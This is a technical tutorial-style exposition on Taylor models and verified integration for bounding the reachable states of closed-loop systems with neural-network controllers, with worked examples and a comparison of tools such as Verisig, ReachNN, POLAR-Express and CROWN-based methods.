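Suppose we want to bound the rate of change of the one-neuron loop, x − 2 tanh(x), for x from −0.5 to 0.5. Since tanh(0.5) is about 0.462, interval arithmetic puts 2 tanh(x) between −0.924 and 0.924. Subtracting that from [−0.5, 0.5] gives a range of about −1.424 to 1.424. The function decreases over the whole domain, so its extremes are at the endpoints and the true range is about −0.424 to 0.424. The interval bound is more than three times too wide because it lets x be 0.5 in the plant and −0.5 in the controller.

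A third-order Taylor model does better. The variable x needs no remainder, since the polynomial x represents it exactly. For tanh, Taylor's theorem gives

tanh(x) = x − x³/3 + (1/120) tanh⁽⁵⁾(ξ) x⁵,

where ξ is some unknown point between 0 and x. (The fourth-order term at 0 is zero, so we can go straight to the fifth derivative.) On this domain the fifth derivative never exceeds 16 in magnitude and x⁵ never exceeds 1/32, so the last term is at most 16/(120 × 32) = 1/240. The rest is arithmetic:

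tanh(x) ∈ x − x³/3 + [−1/240, 1/240]

2 tanh(x) ∈ 2x − 2x³/3 + [−1/120, 1/120]

x − 2 tanh(x) ∈ −x + 2x³/3 + [−1/120, 1/120].

In the last line, the plant's x and the controller's 2x combine algebraically into −x before any interval is involved. The dependency problem then affects only the small remainder.

The polynomial has slope −1 + 2x², which is negative throughout the domain, so its extremes are at the ends, where it equals ±5/12. Adding 1/120 on each side gives a range of ±0.425. Summing absolute coefficients instead would give a wider range of ±0.592.

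### Products, compositions and rounding

When a program multiplies two Taylor models, the product of their polynomials contains terms above the chosen order. Differential algebra drops these terms, but Taylor model arithmetic bounds them over the domain and adds the bound to the remainder. It does the same with the product of each polynomial and the other model's remainder, and with the product of the two remainders.

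For example, multiplying the Taylor model of tanh(x) by x at order 3 gives

x² − x⁴/3 + x·[−1/240, 1/240].

The term −x⁴/3 lies between −1/48 and 0, and the last term lies within ±1/480. The result is x² + [−0.0230, 0.0021], rounded outwards. At x = 0.5 the true value of x tanh(x) is 0.0189 below x², which is inside the interval.

A neuron deeper in a network receives a Taylor model as its input instead of the plain variable x. This input has the form c + q, where c is the constant term and q is everything else, including the remainder. The program expands tanh around c to third order, as before, but now it must also bound the fourth-order error. The fourth derivative of tanh stays below 4.09 in magnitude for every real input, so the error is at most 0.171|q|⁴, which is less than 0.00002 if q stays within ±0.1. The program evaluates the cubic polynomial in q with Taylor model arithmetic and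 adds this error bound to the remainder.

Most functions have no such universal bound, so the program must first find the range of the input. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives an example in which skipping this step produces a false enclosure. It approximates eʸ by 1 + y + y²/2 for y between −0.693 and 0.693, with a remainder of ±0.112, and then substitutes y = cos(x). At x = 0 this gives an enclosure from 2.339 to 2.662, but the true value is e, about 2.718. The algebra is correct, but cos(0) = 1 lies outside the domain on which the remainder is valid. With the remainder for y between −1 and 1, which is ±0.454, the enclosure contains e.

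Rounding errors also go into the remainder. Neher and colleagues give the example of a computer with four decimal digits, where x + 0.3333x becomes 1.333x instead of 1.3333x. For x between −1 and 1 the difference is at most 0.0003, so the program widens the remainder by that much. COSY stores its coefficients as ordinary numbers and corrects for rounding in this way. Eckmann and his co-workers instead stored each coefficient as a narrow interval.

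### Proving that a trajectory stays near a polynomial

A closed loop's flow has no formula to which one could apply Taylor's theorem directly. Berz and Makino (1998), in *Verified Integration of ODEs and Flows Using Differential Algebraic Methods*, prove the remainder another way. They first rewrite the differential equation x' = g(x) as an integral equation,

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ g(x(s)) ds.

The right-hand side is an operator that takes one function of time and returns another. Its fixed points, the functions it returns unchanged, are exactly the solutions of the differential equation. The program therefore guesses a tube around a polynomial and checks that the operator maps every function in the tube back into the tube.

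One step of the one-neuron loop is short enough to check by hand. Let x₀ lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and let t run from 0 to 0.1. The terms of the flow up to third order in x₀ and t together are

p(t) = x₀(1 − t + t²/2).

We guess a remainder of ±0.01 and let y(t) be any continuous function that stays within 0.01 of p(t). Then |y| never exceeds 0.51. The loop's rate of change differs from −y by 2(y − tanh(y)), whose magnitude is at most (2/3)|y|³, and therefore at most 0.0885.

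If the rate were exactly −p, the operator would return x₀(1 − t + t²/2 − t³/6). The extra t³ term moves the output away from p(t) by at most 0.0001. The difference between y and p, up to 0.01 over a time of 0.1, adds at most 0.0010, and the neuron's saturation adds at most 0.0885 × 0.1 = 0.00885. The total is at most 0.00995, which is less than 0.01, so the operator maps the tube into itself.

The proof ends with Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a nonempty compact convex set into itself has a fixed point. The tube is convex because the average of two functions in it is also in it. It becomes compact if we keep only functions whose slope stays below a fixed limit, a condition the operator's outputs already meet. So a solution lies in the tube. Because the loop is smooth, each starting state has only one solution, so this is the real trajectory. A trajectory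 that starts at 0.5 is therefore within 0.01 of 0.4525 at t = 0.1. Numerical integration gives 0.4588.

The proof covers every time in the step, from 0 to 0.1. The polynomial can come from any source, including an ordinary, unverified calculation, because a poor polynomial only makes the remainder wider.

The check fails for a guess of ±0.005, which produces a total of about 0.009, so the program would have to widen the guess and try again. Sometimes no guess works. In this example, the operator multiplies the width of the tube by the step length, so with steps of 1 or more the output is always wider than the tube, and the program has to take shorter steps.

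Berz and Makino used the method with expansions up to order twelve and obtained verified results accurate to as many as thirteen digits.

### Why do remainders grow?

After the first step, the one-neuron loop's state is 0.905x₀ + [−0.01, 0.01], which is the starting set for the second step. Repeating the check requires a remainder of 0.019. Part of the increase is new truncation error, but the inherited 0.01 also grows, even though a deviation of that size in the real loop would shrink by 6 to 10 per cent during the step.

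The check cannot use this shrinkage. Once an error is in the remainder interval, the program stores only its largest possible size. The term −y in the rate of change should reduce the error, but interval arithmetic adds widths whatever the sign. Each step therefore turns an inherited error r into a remainder of at least r/(1 − 0.1), or 1.11r. Over fifty steps the remainder grows by a factor of 194, while a real deviation near zero would shrink to 0.7 per cent of its original size.

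With several state variables, the wrapping effect makes this worse. Neumaier gives an example in which each step turns an error (a, b) into

(6.2a − 3.8b, 6.3a − 3.7b).

The eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so in the long run real errors double at each step. But if we know only that a and b lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives bounds of 6.2 + 3.8 = 10 for the first component and 6.3 + 3.7 = 10 for the second. The bound grows tenfold at each step and reaches ten billion after ten steps.

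### Three ways to slow the growth

One remedy is to keep the remainders symbolic. The program gives the error from each step its own symbol, with a known range, and updates only the matrix in front of it. It multiplies the matrices together before applying them to any interval, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. In Neumaier's example, the product of ten matrices turns errors of at most 1 into errors of at most about 7,200, instead of ten billion. Every step adds new symbols, so over a long run the program has to merge old ones from time to time. Symbols help only with the linear part of the error's motion.

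*Shrink wrapping*, a technique of Makino and Berz, removes the remainder interval by enlarging the polynomial. In the one-neuron loop, 0.905x₀ + [−0.01, 0.01] and 0.925x₀ both cover the states from −0.4625 to 0.4625, but the second has no remainder. In the next step, the absorbed error shrinks with the rest of the polynomial.

Neumaier points out that shrink wrapping loses the dependence on the initial conditions the first time a program uses it. After that, x₀ no longer stands for the actual starting state. An engineer could still bound the final states but could not trace a bad one back to the starting state that caused it.

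Shrink wrapping also works badly for long, thin sets. If a set is 1 unit long and 0.002 thick, with a remainder of ±0.001 in each direction, covering the remainder requires doubling the thickness. Shrink wrapping scales the whole polynomial, so it doubles the length too. Sets become thin like this whenever the dynamics contract much faster in one direction than in another.

*Preconditioning* avoids both problems by splitting the Taylor model in two. The right-hand part converts the starting state into a new variable z, and the left-hand part converts z into the current state. In the one-neuron loop, rounding outwards, one can write

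x = 0.4625z, with z ∈ 1.957x₀ + [−0.0217, 0.0217].

The next step integrates only the left-hand part, for all z from −1 to 1. The starting state does not change with time, so neither does z, and the right-hand part needs no integration. Its remainder stays at 0.0217 while the factor in front of z falls from 0.4625 to about 0.42, so the inherited error shrinks as it should. With several variables, the left-hand part can be a rotated box aligned with the set's longest direction. This is called QR preconditioning, after the matrix factorisation that finds the rotation, and it corresponds to Lohner's method for intervals.

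Neher and colleagues tested these choices on linear systems with three variables, starting from a box 0.002 wide. The enclosures of the first variable at time 100 were as follows.

| System | Untreated remainders | Shrink wrapping | QR preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | ±3.7 × 10²² | ±1.5 × 10¹¹¹ | 0.1456 to 0.1473 |
| Rotation | ±7.9 × 10³⁶ | 1.492 to 1.495 | 1.492 to 1.495 |
| Both | ±9.2 × 10⁴³ | ±1.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 1.346 to 1.349 |

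All nine enclosures are correct, but five are useless. Neher and colleagues had expected the untreated method to handle pure contraction and could not explain why it failed. The one-neuron loop suggests a reason. If the check ignores signs, the remainder should grow at the rate the system's matrix would produce without its minus signs. Growth at that rate, from an initial remainder of 1 to 2 × 10⁻¹³, reproduces the untreated result for all three systems.

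Preconditioning takes a while to tighten the bounds. In a nonlinear example, u' = v and v' = u², Neher and colleagues found that after two steps the preconditioned remainder for u was nearly three times as wide as the one without preconditioning. The best choice of left-hand part was an open question when they wrote. In *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases*, Bünger (2021) reviews several choices, including curvilinear coordinates, and implements them in the interval software INTLAB.

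Another approach makes the new error at each step easier to handle. In *Defect-based ODE Solvers based on Taylor Model Methods*, Berz and Makino measure how far a polynomial is from satisfying the differential equation and integrate that discrepancy. They express the resulting error as a polynomial too, which reduces the dependency problem within the remainder.

### Neumaier's criticism

Berz had claimed that Taylor models led to a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect". In his 2002 review, Neumaier called this unfounded because it rested on no theory and very few examples. He accepted that curved sets reduce the wrapping caused by nonlinearity, but objected that the remainder is still a box and so still wraps, and that rounding errors alone are enough to start its growth. He also expected shrink wrapping to fail on systems that stretch in one direction and contract in another, including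 some simple ones with two variables.

The tests by Neher and colleagues support him on both points. Taylor arithmetic alone failed on all three linear systems, and shrink wrapping failed on the two in which directions contracted at different rates. With QR preconditioning, Taylor models only matched Lohner's interval method on these problems.

Taylor models have an advantage when the solution set bends. On the nonlinear example, with starting intervals 0.1 wide, Lohner's program AWA failed at t = 3.75, while COSY, which uses Taylor models, still produced useful enclosures at t = 6. Both programs used order 18 and QR coordinates, and Neher and colleagues attribute the difference to COSY's ability to represent non-convex sets. Neumaier reports a similar result for an asteroid's orbit. After Makino tuned both programs, COSY's overestimation per revolution was about a thousandth of AWA's, but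 COSY took about 60 times as much computing time.

Taylor models with preconditioning can follow large, bending sets much further than interval methods can. Where an interval method succeeds, though, it is often faster.

Neumaier also objected to missing proofs. He argued that nobody could trust a "verified" asteroid orbit until its developers had documented how each step encloses the previous one and proved that their rounding formulas were valid. Lectures in 2002 disclosed much of this before he finished the review. *Taylor models and floating-point arithmetic* later proved that COSY's algorithms for adding two Taylor models, multiplying them, and multiplying one by a number always return valid enclosures. In *Taylor Models*, Traut and Immler (2025) presented a formally verified implementation, meaning that a computer has checked the proof of its correctness.

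Shrink wrapping shows that the demand was reasonable. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gave examples that point to a flaw in Makino and Berz's theorem and in the idea of its proof, and supplied a corrected version. By then the technique had been in use for about fifteen years. The bounds computed with the original theorem were unproved, though not necessarily wrong.

### Does the polynomial have to be a Taylor polynomial?

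Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *POLAR-Express* that a Taylor model can by definition use any polynomial approximation, provided that the remainder interval is valid. This matters because a Taylor polynomial is most accurate at one point, while an enclosure has to be accurate over a whole domain.

The singularities of tanh nearest to 0 are at ±iπ/2 in the complex plane, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only up to about 1.571. Beyond that distance, raising the order eventually makes the remainder larger. The one-neuron loop's region of attraction extends to 1.915, so no single Taylor expansion of the neuron around 0 can cover it accurately. Splitting the domain avoids this limit but leaves more pieces to bound.

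A Chebyshev polynomial can instead match the function at points spread over the whole domain, more densely near the ends. It converges as long as no singularity lies on the domain. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compared the options on the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for x from −4 to 4. The sigmoid's Taylor series around 0 converges only for x between −π and π. The comparison included Bernstein polynomials, which *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) had used to approximate neural controllers because Bernstein polynomials do not require derivatives. The largest errors were as follows:

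| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid's values all lie between 0 and 1, so the Taylor polynomials are useless over this domain. The problem is worse for networks that switch sharply between behaviours. If the input to the sigmoid is ten times as steep, the singularities are a tenth as far away and the largest domain a Taylor expansion can cover is a tenth as wide.

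Xie and Alanwar also prove limits on the benefit of changing basis. If the dynamics are polynomial, the Taylor and Chebyshev methods return identical sets. For sine, cosine and the exponential function, which have no singularities at a finite distance, Chebyshev polynomials cover a domain at most about twice as wide as Taylor polynomials of the same degree. The sine networks that Evans and Armellin trained for spacecraft would therefore gain less from the change than tanh networks. In some of Xie and Alanwar's closed-loop tests, the Taylor enclosures diverged but the Chebyshev enclosures still proved the requirement. Their certificates apply to a plant that advances in discrete steps, each computed with a Runge–Kutta formula. Extending them to a continuous-time plant would require a proven bound on the formula's error and an enclosure of the motion between steps.

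## How is a neural network carried through a Taylor model?

The one-neuron loop adjusts its control continuously, but a flight computer updates the control at fixed intervals. Most verification tools therefore analyse a sampled loop. At the start of each period, the network computes a control u from the current state, and the plant runs with u held constant until the next update. To cover a set of states, a tool bounds the network's output over the set, runs a verified integrator for one period, and starts the next period from the resulting set. The integrator can treat the control as an extra state variable with u' = 0.

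If the single neuron updates every 0.1 time units, the plant x' = x + u has an exact solution over each period:

xₖ₊₁ = 1.105xₖ − 0.210 tanh(xₖ).

This system differs from the continuous loop, so a bound for one does not carry over to the other. Over each period of length h, small deviations are multiplied by 2 − eʰ. If h exceeds ln 3, about 1.10, this factor is larger than 1 in magnitude, so zero is unstable, although it is stable in the continuous loop.

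### Why a box is not enough

The simplest way to bound the network is to compute the smallest and largest control it can produce, but this brings back the dependency problem. For x from −0.5 to 0.5, a tool that keeps only the range of tanh(x) has to include impossible pairs such as x = 0.5 and tanh(x) = −0.462. Keeping even a linear relation between x and tanh(x) removes most of the overestimate.

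| Description of tanh(x) | States after one period |
|---|---|
| Box: ±0.462 | ±0.650 |
| Linear: 0.924x ± 0.0142 | ±0.458 |
| Cubic: x − x³/3 ± 1/240 | ±0.457 |
| Exact | ±0.455 |

With boxes, the enclosure grows in every period. After six periods it reaches ±2.05, outside the region of attraction, while the true states lie within ±0.276.

Huang and colleagues found the same problem in a system with two state variables and a network with two hidden layers. Their interval enclosures grew past the tolerance after 25 updates, but ReachNN kept the dependence on the state and proved that every trajectory reached the target after 35 updates. Tighter output ranges do not solve this problem. On the same system, Wang and colleagues combined the verified integrator Flow* with output ranges from α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, and could not prove the requirement for any of four controllers.

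### A neuron as a differential equation

Since verified integrators already track dependence on the starting state, one option is to turn the network into differential equations too. For a neuron with input z, let h(s) = tanh(sz). Then

h' = z(1 − h²), h(0) = 0,

and the solution at s = 1 is tanh(z). A sigmoid neuron works the same way with h' = zh(1 − h) and h(0) = 1/2.

Verisig, a tool that Ivanov and colleagues published in 2019, uses this approach. At each control update, the integrator pauses the plant, runs the neurons' equations, and returns to the plant with the new control. The rewriting is exact, so all the error comes from the integration. However, each neuron enlarges the system to be integrated, and Huang and colleagues warn that the resulting model can become prohibitively large. The approach also requires differentiable activations, which rules out ReLU.

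In tests, Verisig verified one sigmoid benchmark in 27 seconds, compared with 1,467 seconds for ReachNN. On the 35-update benchmark with a sigmoid network, its enclosures became too large after 22 updates. Verisig 2.0 (2021) instead carries Taylor models through the network layer by layer and uses preconditioning to slow the growth of the remainders, but it still cannot handle ReLU.

### One polynomial for the whole network

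ReachNN replaces the entire network with one Bernstein polynomial. Building it requires only the network's outputs on a grid covering the current states. A polynomial of degree 3 in each of two state variables takes 16 network evaluations, however many layers the network has.

The program then has to prove a bound on the difference between the polynomial and the network. It first multiplies limits on the individual layers to get a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the network's output can change per unit of distance in the state. It then divides the box of states into small cells and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each cell. The polynomial obeys the same limit L, so the difference anywhere in a cell with diagonal D is at most LD more than the difference at its centre.

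The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If L = 10, the box is 0.1 wide in every direction, and LD must be at most 0.001, then two state variables require about 2 million cells and four require 16 trillion. Because L is a product of worst cases, it can also be much larger than the network's steepest actual slope. ReachNN took 3,184 seconds on the two-variable benchmark with a ReLU network. POLAR-Express, a later tool that treats each neuron separately, took less than a second on a different computer.

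### Can a Taylor model handle ReLU?

In 2019, Huang and colleagues argued for using Bernstein polynomials rather than Taylor models. They said that Taylor models require derivatives, so they cannot handle ReLU, and that they have no theoretical upper bound on their error.

The first objection applies to Taylor polynomials, but a Taylor model needs only a polynomial and a proven error interval. ReachNN's output has this form, and the 2019 paper calls it a Taylor model. The second objection is hard to accept for smooth activations, since Taylor's theorem gives such a bound. All five ReachNN researchers later worked on POLAR-Express, which carries Taylor models through ReLU networks.

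POLAR-Express handles ReLU without differentiating it. If a neuron's input is never negative, the output equals the input, with no error. If the input is never positive, the output is exactly zero. POLAR-Express needs an approximation only if the input range includes values on both sides of zero.

In that case the program uses the fact that ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial p never lies below it. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap is largest at zero, where it equals p(0). Moving the polynomial down by half of p(0) therefore leaves an error of at most half of p(0) either way. For inputs from −1 to 1, the second-order polynomial is (x + 1)²/4, and p(0) = 1/4, so

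ReLU(x) ∈ (x + 1)²/4 − 1/8 + [−1/8, 1/8].

The program needs no sampling or Lipschitz constant for this. On a benchmark with three state variables, this rule reduced the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds and gave tighter enclosures than POLAR, the earlier version of the tool.

Raising the polynomial's order reduces the error only slowly because a smooth polynomial cannot match a corner well. The error is ±0.125 at order 2, ±0.094 at order 4 and ±0.068 at order 8. Splitting the starting set can work better if it leaves a neuron with inputs on only one side of zero.

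### One layer, step by step

Let a be the starting state, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose two neurons in one layer have the outputs

h₁ = 0.5a + [−0.05, 0.05], h₂ = −0.3a − 0.1a² + [−0.05, 0.05],

and a ReLU neuron in the next layer receives z = h₁ − h₂. The polynomials combine term by term and the intervals add:

z = 0.8a + 0.1a² + [−0.1, 0.1].

The input therefore lies between −0.8 and 1, so the ReLU formula for [−1, 1] applies. Expanding it gives

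1/8 + z/2 + z²/4 + [−1/8, 1/8].

The program substitutes the Taylor model for z and keeps terms up to a². The linear term contributes 0.4a + 0.05a² and an error of ±0.05. The quadratic term contributes 0.16a². Its third- and fourth-order terms go into the remainder, along with the products that involve the old remainder. The output is

0.125 + 0.4a + 0.21a² + [−0.26, 0.265].

Nearly half of this interval comes from approximating ReLU. Most of the rest comes from the inherited error, and the dropped terms add about 0.04 on each side.

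A box would give the output as [0, 1], which is tighter than the Taylor model's overall range of about −0.33 to 1, since that range includes negative values that ReLU can't produce. The Taylor model is more useful in the loop because, for a given starting state, it limits the output to an interval only 0.525 wide. When the network's output enters the plant's equations, its terms in a can combine with those already there.

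The same steps work for tanh and sigmoid, with either Taylor or Bernstein polynomials. Each activation has only one input, so sampling it takes few points. POLAR-Express tries both polynomials and chooses between them after substitution, because the more accurate one can give the worse result. In an example by Wang and colleagues, one approximation of the sigmoid has a smaller error but a steeper linear term, which magnifies the error already in the input. They report final remainders of about ±0.047 for this approximation and ±0.025 for the other. The coefficients they print give only about ±0.026 for the first, so it is still worse, but probably by much less than reported.

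POLAR-Express also keeps part of the remainder symbolic. In the ReLU example, this would apply to the ±0.05 that passes through the linear term. At every layer, it must update the matrices that multiply all the stored errors, so its running time grows with the square of the number of layers rather than linearly.

### Linear bounds and graphics processors

High-order polynomials are awkward to run on graphics processors, which work best on arrays of fixed size. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, which Keyi Shen and Glen Chou presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, describes a tool that uses much simpler polynomials. Its Taylor models have the form

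c + Az + τBz + I,

where z contains the starting deviations and the time τ. For 72 state variables, A and B have 5,256 entries each, while including every quadratic term would take about 194,000 coefficients. At any fixed time, though, the polynomial is linear in the starting state. The method thus gives up the bent sets that allow higher-order Taylor models to outlast interval methods.

For the network, the tool uses CROWN, a method of linear bound propagation that works backwards from the output. At each activation it replaces the function with a linear upper or lower bound, until it has bounded the output by linear functions of the input. Working backwards can give tighter bounds than working forwards. For example, suppose a neuron's output h is x ± 0.1, and later layers compute h − h along two separate paths. Carrying the error forwards as an interval gives ±0.2. Working backwards, the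 coefficients of h sum to 1 − 1 = 0 before the bounds on h are substituted, so the result is exactly zero.

CROWN normally takes a box as input and may return upper and lower bounds with different slopes. Shen and Chou require the two slopes to be equal, so that the bounds form a linear Taylor model. To accept a Taylor model as input, they compute c + Az + r in a linear layer added in front of the network, where r ranges over the remainder interval. CROWN then bounds the enlarged network over a box of values for z and r, and the control remains a function of the starting state.

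POLAR keeps a polynomial in the starting state throughout, although it has been described as one of the earlier tools that typically pass only intervals between the plant and the network. That description does fit the α,β-CROWN combination that performed poorly in the 2023 tests.

### How fast and how tight?

Shen and Chou tested the tool on 128 random starting sets over ten steps. On a quadrotor model without a network, they compared it with immrax, which uses interval methods on graphics processors. Immrax was slightly faster, but its enclosures were much looser and up to 95 per cent of them became infinite. On a randomly initialised network that predicts the next state, they compared the tool with plain CROWN, which was about 100 times slower but gave slightly tighter enclosures because it bounds all time steps jointly.

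The computation is fast enough to make splitting the starting set practical. In one test, splitting the set into eight pieces reduced the enclosure's volume from 92 to 28 and increased the running time only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty rounds of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume to 18 but took 108 milliseconds.

The largest test has six quadrotors coupled by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables. After 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the position enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulations. The calculation took 0.20 seconds. A ten-joint arm was harder despite having only 40 state variables, so the number of variables is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The enclosure for the arm tip's vertical position was almost twice as wide as the simulated spread, and still 1.4 times as wide after splitting the set of starting states into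 512 pieces. The quadrotor test follows a planned trajectory with known equations of motion, so it is weaker evidence about a 72-variable loop with a neural controller.

Long flights remain difficult to bound. For a quadrotor under a neural controller, Shen and Chou found that the median ratio of enclosure volume to simulated-set volume was 1.9 over the original horizon and 18.6 over a horizon five times as long. The second median excludes the 42 per cent of enclosures that had become infinite. Splitting the starting angles into eight pieces reduced the share of infinite enclosures to 24 per cent and the median ratio to 6.2.

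### Training and planning with enclosures

Because every operation in the tool is differentiable, a training program can find out how each weight affects the size of the enclosure. Shen and Chou add a penalty to the usual training loss:

log(1 + V),

where V is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all steps and state variables. Early in training the enclosures can be so large that this penalty is useless, so they begin with short horizons and lengthen them gradually.

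In tests on 1,000 random starting sets, networks trained this way performed almost as well as ordinary ones and had much tighter enclosures. The penalty does not affect the validity of the bounds, which hold for any weights. It favours networks that are easier to verify, which seems better than training a controller and then finding that no tool can bound it.

The planner also uses enclosures, computing one for each of many sampled action sequences. It penalises sequences that could enter a forbidden region or whose enclosures grow too large, then refines the best one by gradient descent. In simulations of a quadrotor and of a robot pushing a T-shaped object, this planner did about as well as an ordinary one when disturbances were small. When disturbances were large, it succeeded more often than an ordinary planner with ordinarily trained networks, especially on the quadrotor.

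The method also ran on a real robot arm in a qualitative demonstration, replanning about ten times a second, or five with gradient refinement. The method's enclosures apply to a learned model of the object's motion, so they do not guarantee what the physical object will do. Shen and Chou also name contact as an unsolved difficulty.

### Zonotopes

Instead of carrying a Taylor model through the network, a tool can convert it to a different kind of set. A zonotope consists of the points

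c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …,

where each factor β ranges from −1 to 1 and the vectors g are fixed. Multiplying by a weight matrix maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, which makes the linear part of each layer easy. Xie and Alanwar credit Schilling and colleagues with integrating Taylor models and zonotopes for neural control. The plant uses Taylor models and the network uses zonotopes, so the program has to convert between the two at each update.

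Converting a linear Taylor model with an interval remainder to a zonotope loses nothing, since each variable and each remainder becomes a factor. Converting a nonlinear one loses curvature. For example, the parabola (α, α²), with α from −1 to 1, has a squared term that a zonotope cannot express. Because α² lies between 0 and 1, the program can replace it with 1/2 + β/2, where β is a new, independent factor. The resulting set still contains the parabola, but it is a full rectangle.

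A polynomial zonotope avoids this by allowing powers and products of shared factors. It represents the parabola exactly with one factor, as a Taylor model also can. But a polynomial zonotope's factors need not be the starting state and time, which are a Taylor model's variables, so tracing a bad final state back to its start may be harder with a polynomial zonotope.

### Chebyshev polynomials in the loop

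Xie and Alanwar's 2026 method carries polynomial zonotopes through the whole loop. At each activation, it finds the range of the input, replaces the function with a Chebyshev polynomial over that range, and adds a proven error bound. It computes several valid bounds and keeps the smallest. Their comparison method differs only in using Taylor polynomials.

For an activation with its nearest complex singularities directly above and below the centre of the input range, the advantage has a simple formula. Let d be the distance to the singularities and w half the width of the range. Each extra degree multiplies the Taylor error by roughly w/d, while it divides the Chebyshev error by roughly

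d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

When w = d, the Taylor factor is 1, so raising the degree helps little, but the Chebyshev error shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 per degree. For the sigmoid at this width, the degree-4 error was 22 times smaller with Chebyshev polynomials than with Taylor polynomials.

The improvement in closed loops was much smaller. The main test was TORA, a standard benchmark with four state variables in which a neural controller damps an oscillator. With the published starting set, the Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures agreed to eight digits, because the sets were too small for the choice of polynomial to matter. Xie and Alanwar then enlarged the starting set until each method failed. With a sigmoid controller, the Taylor method handled sets up to 76 times the published width and the Chebyshev method up to 102 times. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 times for Taylor and 181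 times for Chebyshev. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark, the Chebyshev limit was only 5 per cent higher than the Taylor limit.

The likely reason is that both methods turn the accumulated error into a box at each step, which causes the wrapping effect. In tests with a sigmoid that switches the plant's damping, the true sets eventually shrank to a point, but both enclosures grew out of control once the box was about 1 wide. Better polynomials cannot fix the wrapping effect, and the researchers suggest tracking the error in rotated coordinates, as Lohner's method does, but leave this to future work.

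Splitting the set also makes up for some of the difference between the Taylor and Chebyshev methods. On an oscillator with nonlinear damping, the Taylor method needed two pieces to cover a set that the Chebyshev method handled whole. The Chebyshev method gave no gain for ReLU controllers and did slightly worse on single ReLU layers.

The Chebyshev method's reported advantage also depended on how tight the Taylor method's error bounds were. In Xie and Alanwar's first runs, the Taylor error bounds for sigmoid-like functions were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors, and the Chebyshev method handled starting sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as wide as the Taylor method did. After they improved the Taylor bounds, the ratio fell to between 1.09 and 1.22.

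## How do derivative bounds over a region give guarantees without a time limit?

A guarantee without a time limit needs an inequality that holds at every state in a region. The eigenvalue test uses derivatives at a single point, so it covers only a neighbourhood of unknown size. Bounding the derivatives over a box can extend the guarantee to a region of known size.

### Automatic differentiation on intervals

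To bound derivatives over a box, a program can run automatic differentiation on intervals instead of numbers. Take the two-neuron network from earlier,

u = −2 tanh(x + v) − tanh(x − v),

and let x run from 0.5 to 0.7 and v from 0.1 to 0.3. The inputs to the neurons then lie in [0.6, 1.0] and [0.2, 0.6]. The slope of tanh is sech²(s) = 1 − tanh²(s), which lies in [0.419, 0.712] for the first neuron and [0.711, 0.962] for the second. Combining these with the chain rule puts ∂u/∂x in [−2.386, −1.549] and ∂u/∂v in [−0.713, 0.124]. A matrix of such intervals is an interval Jacobian.

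An interval Jacobian [J] also bounds the function itself. By the mean value theorem, for every x in the box and any chosen centre c in it,

f(x) ∈ f(c) + [J](x − c).

This is the mean value form. The one-neuron loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x) has derivative 1 − 2 sech²(x), which lies between −1 and −0.572 for x from −0.5 to 0.5. Since x' = 0 at x = 0, the mean value form gives

x' ∈ [−1, −0.572]·x.

The range of x' is therefore at most ±0.5, compared with ±1.424 from plain interval arithmetic and ±0.425 from the third-order Taylor model. Near the equilibrium, however, the mean value form is tighter than the Taylor model, because its interval is multiplied by x and so shrinks to zero as x does. This proves that x' has the opposite sign to x at every nonzero state in the domain, so deviations shrink at least as fast as e^(−0.572t) for all time. The Taylor model cannot determine the sign of x' when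 x is within about 0.008 of zero, because its remainder is ±1/120.

This argument fails on a wider domain because the derivative 1 − 2 sech²(x) is negative only for |x| below 0.881, while the region of attraction extends to 1.915.

### Bounding the remainder to higher order

The range of the derivative is wider than the argument needs. What matters is the slope of the line from the centre to x. For x between −1.9 and 1.9, the derivative of tanh falls as low as 0.086, but tanh(x)/x never falls below 0.503. So tanh(x) ∈ [0.503, 1]·x, and

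x − 2 tanh(x) ∈ [−1, −0.006]·x.

This one bound proves that every trajectory starting within 1.9 of zero converges to it.

Matthew Streeter and Joshua Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, describe a general method for such bounds. At order k they have the form

f(x) ∈ f(c) + f'(c)(x − c) + … + I·(x − c)ᵏ,

where the dots stand for the usual Taylor terms below order k, and I is an interval valid over a stated domain. The method starts from tight intervals for elementary functions and combines them by doing arithmetic on polynomials with interval coefficients. For the one-neuron loop on ±0.5, the third-order bound is

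x' ∈ −x + [0.606, 0.667]·x³.

This remainder shrinks towards the centre, unlike the constant interval in a Taylor model. That suits stability proofs, although Streeter and Dillon applied their method mainly to optimisation and numerical integration.

### Adding the chain rule to the network

Interval Jacobians suffer from the dependency problem because the interval for each entry doesn't record which state produced which value. Linear bound propagation keeps some of that information. As Li and colleagues explain, α,β-CROWN represents a function as a computation graph, with one node for each elementary operation. To bound a gradient, it works backwards from the output, adding a node for each local derivative. The enlarged graph computes the gradient as reverse mode does, and the tool bounds the gradient like any other function. If the bound is too loose to be conclusive, the tool splits the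 box and tries again on each part.

The new nodes multiply slopes together, and a product of two varying quantities is not linear. The usual remedy is the McCormick relaxation. If p ≥ a and q ≥ b, then (p − a)(q − b) cannot be negative, so

pq ≥ bp + aq − ab.

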